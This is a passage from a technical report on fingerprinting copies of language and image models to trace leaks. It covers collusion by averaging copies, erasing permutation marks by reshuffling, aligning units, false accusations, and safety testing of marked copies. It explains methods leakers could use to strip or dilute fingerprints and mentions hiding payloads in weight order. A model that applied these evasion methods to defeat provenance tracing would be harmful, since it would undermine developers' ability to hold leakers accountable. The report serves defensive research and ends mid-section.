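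A dishonest aggregator could defeat tracing without attacking the fingerprints. It could leak the shared model before marking it, or give colluders the secret probabilities that a Tardos code depends on. It could also frame a participant by leaking that participant's marked copy. *ZK-Trace* states that its method can't determine whether the server or the recipient leaked a given copy.

FedTracker also identifies the participant with the highest score as the leaker, however low that score is. If the aggregator leaked the shared model without any individual fingerprint, the ownership watermark would confirm where the model came from, but FedTracker would still wrongly identify a participant as the leaker.

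Letting participants add the marks, as in FedCIP, shifts some power from the aggregator to the suspects. A dishonest participant can skip the marking step, and Shao and colleagues warn that it could plant harmful behaviour in the model while pretending to add a mark. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues mention other researchers' schemes that watermark the model while it stays encrypted, so the aggregator never sees the weights. BlackCATT couldn't work that way as it stands, because its aggregator needs unencrypted access to every copy to simulate collusion.

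*ZK-Trace* places a weaker limit on the aggregation server's power. Before any leak, the server has to commit to each station's codeword, and an independent judge holds the information needed to check it. The server can't replace one station's codeword with another's after a leak, but it still knows the original codeword and could write it into a new copy. Signed delivery receipts would help to prove which copy each station received, but not who leaked it, because the server could have kept an identical copy.

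## Averaging and merging fingerprinted language models

The federated-learning experiments tested collusion on image classifiers, but recipients of a large language model can combine their copies just as easily. Hobbyists who build on public models already merge them commonly, and have made many merges from Miqu, for example.

### Why the average of two copies still works

A developer fingerprints a finished language model by slightly changing the base weights in each recipient's copy. Suppose a weight is 0.500 in the base model, 0.504 in recipient A's copy and 0.497 in recipient B's. The average of the two copies is 0.5005, which is closer to the base value than either copy's weight.

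The same thing happens across the whole model. If θ₀ stands for the base weights and Δ₁ for the changes that mark the first copy, that copy's weights are θ₀ + Δ₁. The average of c copies is

θ₀ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_c)/c

When c colluders average their copies, the base model is unchanged because every copy shares the same base weights, but the marks shrink. If the marks are equally large and unrelated to one another, their average is smaller than a single mark by a factor of √c, so four colluders get a model twice as close to the unmarked one as any of their original copies. Any harm the marks did to the model's quality should shrink as well.

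Hobbyists use the same arithmetic to combine skills. *CTCC* (2025), which proposes a mark for language models, describes a common method called task arithmetic, which multiplies the changes that fine-tuning made to each model by chosen proportions and adds them all to the shared base. Merging a version of Llama 2 tuned for mathematics with one tuned for conversation can produce a model with some of both abilities. This isn't guaranteed, because a network's output isn't proportional to its weights, but the effects of small weight changes tend to add up roughly. Models trained separately from scratch have no shared base, and averaging them usually fails for the same reason that averaging the two-unit network with its swapped version turned 41 into 36.

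Averaging also takes little computation, with one addition and one division per weight. Two recipients of a model with eight billion weights would each have a file of about 16 gigabytes, which an ordinary computer can process.

### Diluting one mark and combining several

Papers use "merging" for two tests. In a dilution test, researchers merge one marked copy with an unmarked model, such as a public mathematics model from the same family. In a collusion test, they merge copies that the developer marked for different recipients.

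Dilution shows whether a mark is still readable at part of its strength. Collusion also weakens the marks, but it creates other problems. Colluders can compare their copies to find the differences. If the copies learned different answers to the same trigger, those answers compete in the merged model. And a mixture of two codewords may resemble a third recipient's, as it did for recipient 293 in the ten-bit example. A scheme can therefore pass every dilution test and still identify the wrong recipient when two others collude.

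White-box marks weaken predictably. For example, the scores of the secret directions fall to 1/√c when c recipients average their copies. Trigger answers can disappear abruptly, because a language model scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and, at its most predictable setting, picks the highest, so the answer changes as soon as averaging lowers the score of one of its tokens below another token's.

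Suppose the usual answer to a trigger scores 5, and marking raises the taught answer's score to 7. This is what happens if merging then shrinks the change, assuming that scores change in proportion to the weights and the usual answer stays at 5:

| Taught answer's original score | Full mark | Half the mark | A quarter of the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (implausible) | 7 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 (plausible) | 7 | 5.5 | 4.75 |

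At half strength, only the plausible answer is still more probable than the usual one, and at a quarter strength neither is. In this simplified picture, a developer who wants a mark to survive merging should teach the model answers that were already fairly probable before training.

### What dilution does to a mark

The first merge tests on language models were encouraging. In 2024 Tianshuo Cong and colleagues found that Instructional Fingerprinting, which trains a model to give a fixed reply to an odd-looking prompt, survived merging. *MergePrint* (2024) then presented a fingerprint designed to survive merging, which persisted even when six models were merged in equal parts.

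*MergePrint* also describes a test close to collusion, which merged two relatives of Llama 2 carrying different marks (WizardMath-7B and the chat version of Llama 2) with a third model, Vicuna-7B. Both marks were still readable. But the two marked models were already different products, and the test did not require picking two culprits from a long list of recipients with similar marks.

Later tests varied the proportions. *CTCC* teaches a model to give a fixed reply when a user contradicts themselves across two messages, for example by saying they dislike drinking water and then that they drank three bottles today. *ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to stop giving its usual answers to 100 questions it had answered confidently, and the missing answers serve as the mark.

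The table shows the percentage of each mark that survived task arithmetic. The Llama model was merged with WizardMath-7B, and each of the other two was merged with its maker's instruction-tuned version of the same model.

| Marked model's share | CTCC, Llama-2-7B | CTCC, Qwen2.5-14B | ForgetMark, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 98% | 92.6% | 100% |
| 40% | 67% | 74.7% | 99% |
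| 30% | 7% | 42.1% | 89% |
| 20% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

All three marks were nearly intact when the marked model made up half of the merge and almost gone when it made up a fifth. A stronger mark survives at a slightly smaller share. When *CTCC* embedded its mark in Llama-2-7B by retraining all the weights instead of a small added set, 81.1% of the mark survived at a share of 30%. However, this lowered the model's average score on a range of standard tests from 0.536 to 0.505, whereas training only the added set had left it at 0.541.

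ForgetMark's high figures need careful interpretation because a model counts as marked when it fails to give the expected answers, and it can fail for other reasons, including damage from a bad merge. Xu and colleagues set their thresholds so that unmarked models almost never counted as marked, but a developer would still want to test the same merge with an unmarked model.

Both papers retested two older marks, Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash, which assigns fixed answers to ordinary-looking questions. The results barely agree:

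| Marked model's share | Instructional Fingerprinting, Llama | Instructional Fingerprinting, Mistral | Chain & Hash, Llama | Chain & Hash, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| 60% | 0% | 87.5% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 87.5% | 80% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 50% | 60% | 0% |

Instructional Fingerprinting looks much better on Mistral, and Chain & Hash looks much better on Llama. However, the models they were merged with also differed. The ForgetMark paper used only eight triggers for Instructional Fingerprinting and ten for Chain & Hash, so a single trigger changes a result by 10 percentage points or more. *CTCC* calls Chain & Hash the most fragile method, which is true for another merging method it tested but not for task arithmetic. Cong's finding that Instructional Fingerprinting survives merging therefore holds for some models and proportions but not others.

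TIES, the other merging method, discards the smaller changes to each model. It then uses a weighted vote to choose the direction of change at each remaining weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. CTCC's mark on Llama survived at 96% and ForgetMark's at 100%, even when the marked model's share was only 10%. This is probably because TIES leaves a model out of the average when it has no remaining change at that weight. If marking raises a weight by 0.010 and the other model's change is discarded, an ordinary 10:90 merger keeps 0.001 of the increase, but TIES can keep all of it. Almost none of Chain & Hash's answers survived TIES on either model, so its mark may depend on many small changes.

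Dilution results also allow a rough guess about whether fingerprints survive collusion. If recipients have separate, non-interfering triggers, averaging A's copy with B's should affect A's mark in the same way as averaging it with an unmarked model. Averaging two copies dilutes each mark to 50%, three to 33% and five to 20%. On these figures, both marks should survive when two colluders average their copies, but averaging five copies would erase nearly all the marks.

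The guess is less useful for a mark like CTCC's, which depends on a general rule. If recipients A and B both have copies that react to contradictions, but with different replies, a user's contradiction could prompt either reply from their merged model, and no dilution test measures which one it gives.

### 24,576 questions with unusual answers

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues designed a fingerprinting scheme with collusion in mind (*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, 2025). Their fingerprint is a large set of queries, each paired with the answer that the marked model should give. They put 24,576 of these pairs into Llama-3.1-8B with little drop in its score on a set of standard tests. Earlier methods could add only a few hundred before the model noticeably deteriorated.

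One reason for wanting so many pairs is that a developer, as with other triggers, may be able to use each one only once.

The queries have to look like something a customer might type. Nasery and colleagues found that random strings of tokens did the least harm to the model, but an operator could easily filter them out, so they had a language model write natural-looking queries of 16 tokens each.

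Natural queries create a new difficulty if the answers are random. Teaching a model to complete a sensible English sentence with an arbitrary word takes a large change to its behaviour, and a thousand such changes add up. Nasery and colleagues solved this by choosing answers that the model considered unlikely but not absurd, in two steps:

1. List the possible next tokens from most to least likely, and set aside the top of the list until the tokens set aside account for 80% of the probability. This group is called the nucleus.
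2. Pick one of the next three tokens at random.

Imagine that a query ends "for a walk in the mountains, always pack a", and the model gives these probabilities:

| Next word | Probability | Running total | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| map | 40% | 40% | nucleus |
| coat | 25% | 65% | nucleus |
| torch | 17% | 82% | nucleus |
| hat | 6% | 88% | candidate |
| rope | 4% | 92% | candidate |
| flask | 3% | 95% | candidate |
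| all others | 5% | 100% | not used |

The developer might draw "rope" and train the copy to output it. An unmarked copy that always picks its most likely word would output "map". The answers chosen in practice were less likely than "rope" is in this example, with an average probability of 1.4% before training.

The random draw also limits coincidences. A model whose maker doesn't know which of the three candidates the developer drew can match it at most one time in three on average. For M pairs and k candidates, the chance that an unrelated model gives more than m matching answers is at most

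exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

With 100 pairs and three candidates, more than 60 matches would occur by chance less than once in a million tries, so a count that high is evidence that the suspect model descends from the developer's. Whether the matches also identify the recipient who supplied the suspect model depends on how the developer distributed the pairs.

Nasery and colleagues tried to protect the model's other abilities in two ways. They made about a quarter of the training material ordinary text generated by the unmarked model, and after each training step they blended the weights, using one-quarter new and three-quarters original. This blending keeps every copy close to the base model, which probably also makes the copies easier for colluders to average.

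The pairs also persisted through ordinary fine-tuning better than those of the two earlier methods in the comparison. The fine-tuning used Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers.

### Why colluders must share some pairs

If every recipient had a separate set of pairs, colluders could run their copies side by side and compare the answers. Copies of one model agree on most questions, so a disagreement would suggest that one copy had learned a special answer, which the colluders could then withhold. Nasery and colleagues address this by making the sets overlap. The developer assigns each pair to each recipient at random with the same probability p, so any small group of recipients will have some pairs in common.

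Their theorem assumes, much like the marking assumption, that when all the colluders' copies give the same answer, the coalition gives it too. Where the copies disagree, the coalition can choose which answer to give. The developer sends every query and, for each recipient, counts the returned answers that the recipient's copy had learned. The recipient with the highest count is the suspect.

Suppose there are N recipients, of whom K collude, and the developer accepts a chance δ of failing to identify a colluder. For two or more colluders, the proof sets p = 1/(2K) and requires a total number of pairs

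M ≥ (2K)^K × 4K × ln(2N/δ)

For a thousand recipients, two colluders and a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, ln(2N/δ) is ln 2,000,000, or about 14.5. The developer needs

M = 4² × 8 × 14.5 ≈ 1,858 pairs

Each copy learns a quarter of the fingerprint pairs, or about 464. Two colluders share about a sixteenth of all the pairs, or 116, and can't tell these from ordinary questions because their copies agree on the answers. Both colluders get credit for all 116. An innocent recipient's copy had a one in four chance of learning each of those pairs, so that recipient should get credit for about 29, give or take 5.

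The colluders can't easily narrow the gap between their counts and those of innocent recipients by giving more of the taught answers. Each extra taught answer comes from at least one colluder's copy, so it raises that colluder's count by one, but it has only a one-in-four chance of raising an innocent recipient's count.

The drawback is how quickly the numbers grow:

| Colluders | Pairs in total | Pairs in each copy |
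|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,858 | 464 |
| 3 | 37,607 | 6,268 |
| 4 | about 951,000 | about 119,000 |
| 5 | about 29 million | about 2.9 million |

Llama-3.1-8B held 24,576 fingerprint pairs, which is enough to trace a leak by three colluders. Four colluders would require nearly five times as many pairs in each copy. The formula gives a sufficient number of pairs, so fewer may work in practice, but that number rises so steeply with the number of colluders that a better constant wouldn't help much.

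The evidence shrinks if more people collude than the developer planned for. With the 1,858 pairs meant for two colluders, a group of three would still have about 29 in common, but a group of five would have fewer than two.

The problem is the fixed probability, because when each pair goes to one recipient in ten, five colluders will all have a given pair only once in 100,000 times. A Tardos code avoids this by varying the probability from pair to pair, so colluders will usually share the pairs that go to nearly everybody. It needs much the same assumption about colluders, and a 1 in the codeword means that the copy learned the pair. By the result of Laarhoven and de Weger described earlier, fewer than 8,300 pairs would be enough for five colluders among a thousand recipients, at the same risk of accusing anyone innocent. Each copy would contain about half of the pairs, well below the number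 that Llama-3.1-8B has already held. The calculation assumes that the developer can read the answers reliably, but in theory, assigning pairs with a Tardos code looks much better than using either a fixed probability or separate pairs.

In the experiments, as in the theorem, more pairs made colluders easier to catch. But the coalitions in that work run several copies and choose among their answers. Nasery and colleagues also merged marked models with unmarked ones (dilution), but they did not average copies marked for different recipients.

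### The untested case

Averaging suits a leaker better than running the copies side by side. Running five copies takes about five times the computing power for every answer, and the colluders have to operate the service themselves. Averaging gives them a single model that needs no more computing power than the original and that they can sell or post as a file.

A pair shared by all the colluders may not survive averaging. Two copies may have learned the same answer through different weights, in which case averaging halves both sets of changes. In the classifier experiments described earlier, averaging sometimes produced answers that no colluder's copy had learned, and in one federated test it ruined the triggers almost completely. Those triggers were noise images, though, and a language model's pairs may survive better if they match ordinary sentences with plausible answers.

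The following results come closest to covering several recipients of one large language model:

| Scheme | What the researchers combined | How they read the mark | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPMoE | Up to eight licensees' copies, averaged equally | From the weights | Unequal mixtures, heavy fine-tuning afterwards |
| Invariant-based watermark | Up to eight users' copies, averaged | From the weights | How often an innocent user would pass |
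| Nasery and colleagues | Answers from several recipients' copies | From answers | Averaged copies |
| *MergePrint* | Two differently marked models and a third model | From answers | Larger coalitions, innocent recipients |
| *CTCC* and ForgetMark | One marked model and one unmarked model | From answers | Any collusion between recipients |

A developer who obtains the file is therefore fairly well placed to trace the leak, at least when the colluders simply average their copies. The developer is much worse off if the colluders put the averaged model behind a paid service, because none of the black-box results in the table shows how well tracing would work for a realistic list of recipients.

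More dilution tests would not settle this. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) proposes another ownership mark and lists merging among the attacks it should withstand, but assumes a thief with only one stolen model. A useful collusion test would issue at least a few dozen copies of one language model, average random groups of them, query the averaged models and count how often the developer accused somebody outside the group. Independent tests of the same marks would also be valuable, because *EverTracer*, *CTCC* and *ForgetMark* all come from Zhejiang University and the company GenTel.io.

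*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that users of image generators can also combine their copies into a model whose fingerprint doesn't reliably match any of theirs, and that this weakness is widespread among current methods. It proposes issuing copies that stop working properly when combined, instead of tracing the combined model afterwards.

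Averaging largely preserves the attention patterns that can identify a model's ancestors. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures these patterns without adding any mark to the model. It changes one word in a sentence, for example from "parallel lines never intersect" to "always intersect", and measures how the model's attention shifts among the words. A model made by merging the weights of three others scored above 0.95 out of 1 for similarity to each of its parents, while unrelated families scored below 0.22. But like other inherent traits, these patterns are practically the same in every recipient's copy, so they can't show who supplied the copies.

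## The cost of giving every recipient a different but equivalent copy

A developer with a thousand recipients needs a thousand versions of one model, each with its own fingerprint and all equally good. The fastest methods make a copy in seconds, while training each one separately could take years. Checking that the copies are equally good and equally safe can take longer than making them.

### From days per copy to seconds

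Image generators are the clearest comparison, because researchers have wanted for years to trace fake pictures to individual users. In these models the fingerprint appears as a faint pattern in every image, so the developer can read it without access to the weights.

One early method hid a codeword in the training pictures and trained a new generator for each user, which took three to five days per copy, according to *Responsible Disclosure of Generative Models Using Scalable Fingerprinting* (Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues, 2020). That paper's own method trains one generator together with a second network, which converts any 128-bit codeword into scaling factors for the generator's filters. Calculating these factors and multiplying the filters by them produces a new copy in five seconds. A third network decodes the codeword from the generator's images and gets more than 99% of the bits right.

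The shared training has to include thousands of codewords. When Yu and colleagues trained with only 100, the reader recovered 54% of the bits in new codewords, barely better than guessing. With 10,000, it recovered 98.8%. The images also became slightly less realistic. For faces, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures rose from 9.37 to 11.50.

Those generators made small pictures of faces, bedrooms and cats. Kim, Min and colleagues (*WOUAF*, 2023) applied a similar idea to Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. They fine-tuned the existing model once and could then make each user's copy in under a second. The realism score hardly changed (24.48 before and 24.42 after). They also timed two methods that fine-tune a model separately for every user. Stable Signature took less than a minute per copy, and the other took 8.4 hours.

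### Making copies of a language model

Training a leading language model costs far too much to repeat for every recipient, but short fine-tuning is affordable, at least for smaller models. Nasery and colleagues taught 24,576 question-and-answer pairs to a model with eight billion weights. Each pair has 17 tokens, and training needs about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so one pass through the pairs takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations. A processor that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish one pass in 100 seconds and fifty passes in under an hour and a half. This rough estimate suggests that a developer could easily fine-tune a separate copy for each of forty partners, but not for each of a million users.

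A developer can also train the changes once and add them to each copy. *Fingerprint Vector* (2024) fine-tunes a mark into one model, subtracts the unmarked weights and adds the difference to other models built on the same base. This puts the same mark in every model, but tracing needs a different mark for each recipient. PPMoE, described earlier, gives each licensee a different mark by choosing 16 of 64 trained changes. After the initial training, a new copy takes only a few additions per changed weight.

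Other methods calculate the changes from a secret key, without any training. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* solves a set of linear equations to find new values for each user's secret locations. It also adds noise elsewhere in the same table of weights, so that colluders can't find the marks by comparing their copies. *EditMark* (2025) uses questions with several correct answers. For example, a prime number between 10 and 20 can be 11, 13, 17 or 19, so a developer who edits the weights to favour one of these stores two bits without teaching the model anything false. *EditMark* claims that its edits don't reduce performance.

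Even without training, the calculation can take minutes. *SEAL* (2025), an ownership watermark, takes 188 seconds to find suitable changes for 64 bits and 117 seconds for the remaining steps, including a test reading.

Rearranging the weights is faster. In 2023, Fernandez and colleagues timed their method on two CPU cores. Reordering parts of the network took 3.5 seconds for a model with seven billion weights and 37 seconds for one with 70 billion. The slowest rearrangement, which rotates pairs of values inside the attention layers, took 106 seconds on the larger model.

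| Method | Model | Time per copy | Time for 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | Small image generator | 3–5 days | 8–14 years |
| Fine-tuning (Stable Signature) | Stable Diffusion | under 1 minute | under 17 hours |
| Shared training, then scaling (Yu and colleagues) | Small image generator | 5 seconds | 83 minutes |
| Shared training, then scaling (Kim and colleagues) | Stable Diffusion | under 1 second | under 17 minutes |
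| Calculated changes (*SEAL*) | Language model | 5 minutes | 3.5 days |
| Reordering (Fernandez and colleagues) | Language model, 70 billion weights | 37 seconds | 10 hours |

The researchers used different hardware, so only large differences are meaningful. The figures in the last column apply if one machine makes the copies one after another.

### 43,250 bits in the order of the units

Swapping the two units in the earlier toy network changed its weights but not its answers. The same works for a layer of any size. Suppose a network takes an input x and calculates

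y = W₂σ(W₁x)

W₁ has one row for each hidden unit, W₂ has one column for each, and σ is a function that acts on each unit separately. A permutation matrix P puts the units in a new order, and its transpose Pᵀ restores the old one. If the developer replaces W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, the output is

W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

The first step works because reordering the units before or after σ gives the same result, and the second because PᵀP undoes itself.

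The order of the units can therefore carry a message. Three units have six possible orders, enough to encode two bits, and n units can encode log₂(n!) bits. For 4,096 units this is 43,250 bits, although a developer needs only ten bits to number a thousand recipients.

Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, calculated that capacity for Mistral 7B, which has 4,096 channels carrying information from layer to layer. A developer must use the same channel order throughout the model, but can order the units separately within each of the 32 feed-forward blocks, which process each token by itself. Together, the channel and unit orders can store 5.7 million bits. Wood and Stringer stored an animated picture of about 700 kilobytes in the order of the weights and recovered it perfectly.

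Using the full capacity makes the message fragile, because their method finds the order by sorting the weights, and rounding or pruning can change how they sort. Fernandez and colleagues use far less of the capacity. For each block, they pick 256 random orders in advance, and the choice among them encodes one byte. To read the byte, the developer applies all 256 orders to the original weights and checks which version is closest to the leaked copy. Rounded or fine-tuned weights still resemble the right version much more than the other 255. Xu and colleagues also describe writing the user's number in a Reed–Solomon code, whose extra symbols let the developer correct some misread ones.

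### Averaging copies with different orders

If two recipients average copies whose units are in different random orders, they get a broken model, because they combine nearly every unit with an unrelated one. Of 4,096 units, only one on average is in the same place in both copies.

*Disrupting Model Merging* (2025) recommends rearrangement for this reason. Training ends in a region of weights where the model works well. A rearranged copy is in a distant region where it works equally well, but the weights halfway between the two usually work badly.

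Colluders can get around this by lining up the units first. *Model Unmerging* (2025) points out that anyone with the original pre-trained model can recover the order by finding the pairing that minimises the distance between its weights and the copy's. Two colluders can do this without the original by matching one copy to the other. If the copies differ only in the order of their units, every unit has an exact partner, so lining up B's copy with A's reproduces A's copy, including A's fingerprint, and averaging the two gains nothing.

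Alignment matters more when the copies also contain small additive marks, because colluders who align the copies can then average those marks away. Alignment tools are improving. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) aligns models using reordering, rotations and other invertible transformations. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) extends alignment to pretrained models with billions of weights. Matching two copies of one model should be easier than matching two models with different training. Rearrangement will stop casual averaging, but a developer shouldn't rely on it against skilled colluders.

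Colluders can also swap whole blocks between copies. Each feed-forward or attention block computes the same function in every copy, however its units are arranged, so a model with some blocks from copy A and the rest from copy B works as well as either. The developer can still trace the leak, because each block carries the mark of the copy it came from. If five colluders assemble a model with 64 marked blocks, at least one of them must have supplied 13 or more. An innocent recipient has a one in 256 chance of matching any given block, and less than one chance in a billion billion of matching 13 or more.

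### Erasing the mark by reordering again

One recipient acting alone has an easier way out, which is to reorder the units again, as Fernandez and colleagues warn.

Wood and Stringer tested how well this works by applying random orders in which no unit keeps its old position, both between layers and inside the feed-forward blocks. This moved every weight and destroyed the stored picture. Afterwards, Mistral 7B's top-ranked next token still matched the original model's in 98.75% of cases. A leaker would hardly notice the loss, and erasing the mark takes about as long as adding it.

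Combining several kinds of rearrangement helps only until the leaker learns about all of them. If a leaked model matches the original after alignment, but the order of its weights matches no issued copy, that would at least suggest that somebody scrambled it deliberately.

Marks in the values of the weights are safer from shuffling, because the developer can restore the original order before reading them. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* includes this step. A developer could therefore use both kinds of mark, with the order to identify careless leakers quickly and a value-based fingerprint to identify leakers who know how to shuffle.

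### Storing and sending the copies

A model with 65 billion weights takes 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a thousand complete copies take 130 terabytes. Storing them would cost about $2,600 a month at a monthly price of two cents per gigabyte. A large company could afford this, but it would have to guard a thousand files that are each as valuable as the original.

Keeping the original and a record of how to rebuild each copy is simpler than storing every copy. In Fernandez and colleagues' scheme, the record for a model with 80 layers takes 160 bytes per recipient, or 160 kilobytes for a thousand recipients, plus the secret list of orders. A fingerprint that changes a million weights, in the same secret places for everyone, needs about two megabytes per recipient, or two gigabytes for a thousand. Repeating fine-tuning may not reproduce every bit of a copy, so the developer should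 store the difference between each fine-tuned copy and the original. If fine-tuning has changed every weight, that difference may be nearly as large as the model.

The same shortcut doesn't work for delivery, because a recipient who got the original and a small personal file of changes could discard the file and leak the unmarked original. Each recipient has to receive a finished copy, which the developer can make on request. Kim and colleagues suggest this approach for model-hosting sites, which would mark the model at download and record the fingerprint in a database. For a model with 70 billion weights, reordering takes 37 seconds and sending the 140-gigabyte copy over a one-gigabit connection takes about 19 minutes, so marking adds little to the wait.

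Sending unmarked files is much cheaper, because everyone can use the same ones:

- **Caching.** Delivery companies keep popular files on servers near their users, so one stored copy can supply hundreds of downloads. A personal copy has only one legitimate user, so storing it nearby saves almost nothing.
- **Peer-to-peer distribution.** Torrent users can exchange pieces of a file only if the pieces are identical. Rearranging the whole model changes practically all of them.
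- **Shared checksums.** LLaMA's users could compare their files with one public list. With marked copies, the developer would have to sign a separate checksum for each recipient. This shows that a download arrived intact, but not that it contains the same model as everybody else's.
- **Add-ons.** People often publish a small set of changes that adapts a model to a task. An add-on that someone trained on one arrangement of the units may fail on another, so recipients would lose the benefit of one another's work.

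Confining the fingerprint to one part of the model would keep most of these benefits. In the 65-billion-weight LLaMA model, the table that converts tokens into numbers has 32,000 rows of 8,192 values, or about 0.5 gigabytes. If only that table differed, the other 99.6% of the data could be the same for everyone. But every recipient would then know which file contains the mark and could attack it by retraining only that table.

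### What counts as equivalent

In exact arithmetic, a rearranged copy gives identical outputs. But computers round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

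These errors occasionally change a model's next token. Fernandez and colleagues found that reordering changed 0.2% of predicted tokens, and that combining all their rearrangements changed 1.8%. Wood and Stringer used a 16-bit format with few significant digits and found about 98.7% agreement on the most likely token for Mistral 7B and 97.1% for gpt-oss-20b. When they ran a smaller model, TinyLlama, at 32 bits, agreement rose from 98.8% to 100%, which is strong evidence that rounding caused the disagreements.

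Small rates of disagreement add up over a long answer. If two copies agree on 98.7% of tokens and the disagreements are independent, they will produce the same 500 tokens only about once in 700 tries. They will usually diverge where two words were almost equally likely, so neither answer is necessarily worse. Rounding weights to eight bits, which most users accept, caused a similar rate of disagreement in Mistral 7B. An unmarked copy can also give different answers on different hardware, so requiring identical text is too strict for most purposes.

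Equal benchmark scores are a looser standard. Nasery and colleagues used the model's score on OpenLLM, a collection of standard tests, to judge whether their fingerprints harmed it. Two copies can each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly yet disagree about 100 of them, if each gets 50 right that the other gets wrong. Averages also hide losses on particular tasks, such as the six points that one of PPMoE's marked models lost on a programming test.

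A copy can keep its benchmark scores but become more willing to help with dangerous requests, because training a model to refuse can have little effect on how well it answers exam questions. Further training can weaken refusals even if the new text is harmless. OpenLLM scores, next-token agreement on encyclopaedia text and the realism of images would not reveal weaker refusals.

### When testing one copy covers the others

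Suppose a developer fully evaluates the safety of the original model and then issues a thousand marked copies. Whether the results also apply to the copies depends mainly on how the developer made them.

Reordering a copy only moves its numbers around, so anyone with the key can move them back and check that every bit matches the model that passed the evaluation. An outside auditor could do this too, if the developer shared the key in confidence. Only rounding differences remain, and these seem to depend little on the order chosen. In five trials on Mistral 7B, the average agreement was 98.67% and the worst was 98.61%. Repeating the safety tests on a few reordered copies would still be sensible, because the published comparisons used ordinary sentences, not dangerous requests.

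No check this simple exists for fine-tuned copies or for fingerprints that change the values of the weights. Testing one copy can show that the marking method is able to produce a safe copy, but not that it always does. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one copy in a hundred fails, the developer would have to test about 300 randomly chosen copies and find no failures.

Each of those tests requires many requests because failures are rare. Suppose the original answers one dangerous request in 1,000, and a marked copy answers two. An evaluator would need to send more than 20,000 requests to each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Testing 300 copies would require about seven million responses.

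A cheaper plan would combine several kinds of evidence:

1. Run a short automatic comparison on every copy before sending it, using the same prompts for the copy and the original. The prompts should include dangerous requests that the original only narrowly refuses.
2. Carry out the full evaluation on a random sample, and also on the copies that differed most from the original in the first step.
3. If the developer assembles copies from trained parts, test each part separately as well as random combinations. PPMoE has four choices at each of 16 positions, which gives 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible copies, so nobody can test them all.

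For black-box fingerprints, the developer should also review every recipient's list of secret questions and answers, including the lists for copies outside the test sample. Each copy has learned special answers to its own questions, and an evaluator who doesn't know the questions is unlikely to ask them. Most of these answers are harmless, such as recommending a rope instead of a map for a mountain walk, but an unusual answer about the dose of a medicine could hurt someone.

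## How an innocent recipient can be blamed

A developer who has issued a thousand good copies can still name the wrong recipient when one of them leaks. This can happen in four ways:

1. A suspect model matches an innocent recipient's codeword by chance.
2. Colluders mix their copies and produce somebody else's codeword, as recipients 421 and 305 did to recipient 293 in the ten-bit example.
3. Somebody at the developer leaks a copy with a recipient's mark in it, or records the wrong name beside a codeword.
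4. The reading and the record are both correct, but a thief took the copy from the recipient, or one employee released it without permission.

Longer codewords and stricter thresholds reduce chance matches and protect innocent recipients from colluders. They don't help with planted marks, clerical mistakes or theft.

### A thousand comparisons for every leak

After reading a fingerprint, the developer compares it with every recipient's codeword, and each comparison could produce a false match. Suppose 1,000 recipients are innocent, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false match, and the errors are independent. The chance of no false matches is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the developer has about a 63% chance of accusing at least one innocent recipient. If the error rate is one in a million, that chance falls to about 0.1%.

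Errors in real models may not be independent, since a retrained classifier's bias towards certain labels can make several innocent recipients match at once. But the chance of accusing at least one of them is still at most the sum of their individual chances. If each of 1,000 innocent recipients has a one-in-a-million chance of matching, the chance of accusing at least one is at most 0.1%.

To be 95% confident from testing alone that the false-match rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million independent comparisons with innocent recipients and no false matches. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González set that limit for their digit classifiers, but their 2,500 groups of six recipients allow only 235,000 such comparisons, so the evidence that the classifiers meet it is mostly theoretical.

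The risk of a false accusation also grows with the number of suspect models checked. A developer who checks 500 unrelated models against 1,000 recipients makes 500,000 comparisons. If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false accusation is 39%.

Checking a second fingerprint that uses separate secrets, such as a white-box fingerprint after a black-box one, can reduce the risk of blaming an innocent recipient. If false matches on the two are independent and each has a probability of one in a thousand, the probability of both is one in a million.

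### How likely is the accused to be guilty?

The error rate is the chance that an innocent recipient will match. The chance that a matching recipient is innocent can be much higher, because it also depends on the prior, which is how likely that recipient seemed to be the leaker before anyone read the fingerprint.

Suppose a developer with 1,000 recipients tests 10,000 services for fingerprints, and one in a hundred of those services is running a leaked copy. The test always identifies the leaker when there is one, and each test has a one-in-a-million chance of matching any given innocent recipient.

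| | Number |
|---|---|
| Services running a leaked copy | 100 |
| Correct accusations | 100 |
| Comparisons with innocent recipients | about 10 million |
| False accusations | about 10 |

About one accusation in eleven is false, even though the error rate is one in a million. If half of the services were running leaked copies, the developer would make 5,000 correct accusations and still about ten false ones, so about one accusation in 500 would be false.

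Before testing for a fingerprint, a developer can check that a suspect model is its own, using an ownership watermark or a comparison of the weights. This rules out unrelated models, which raises the prior probability that a recipient leaked the model. But a match doesn't show that a recipient did, since a thief might have taken the unmarked original from the developer's servers.

### Colluders who choose a victim

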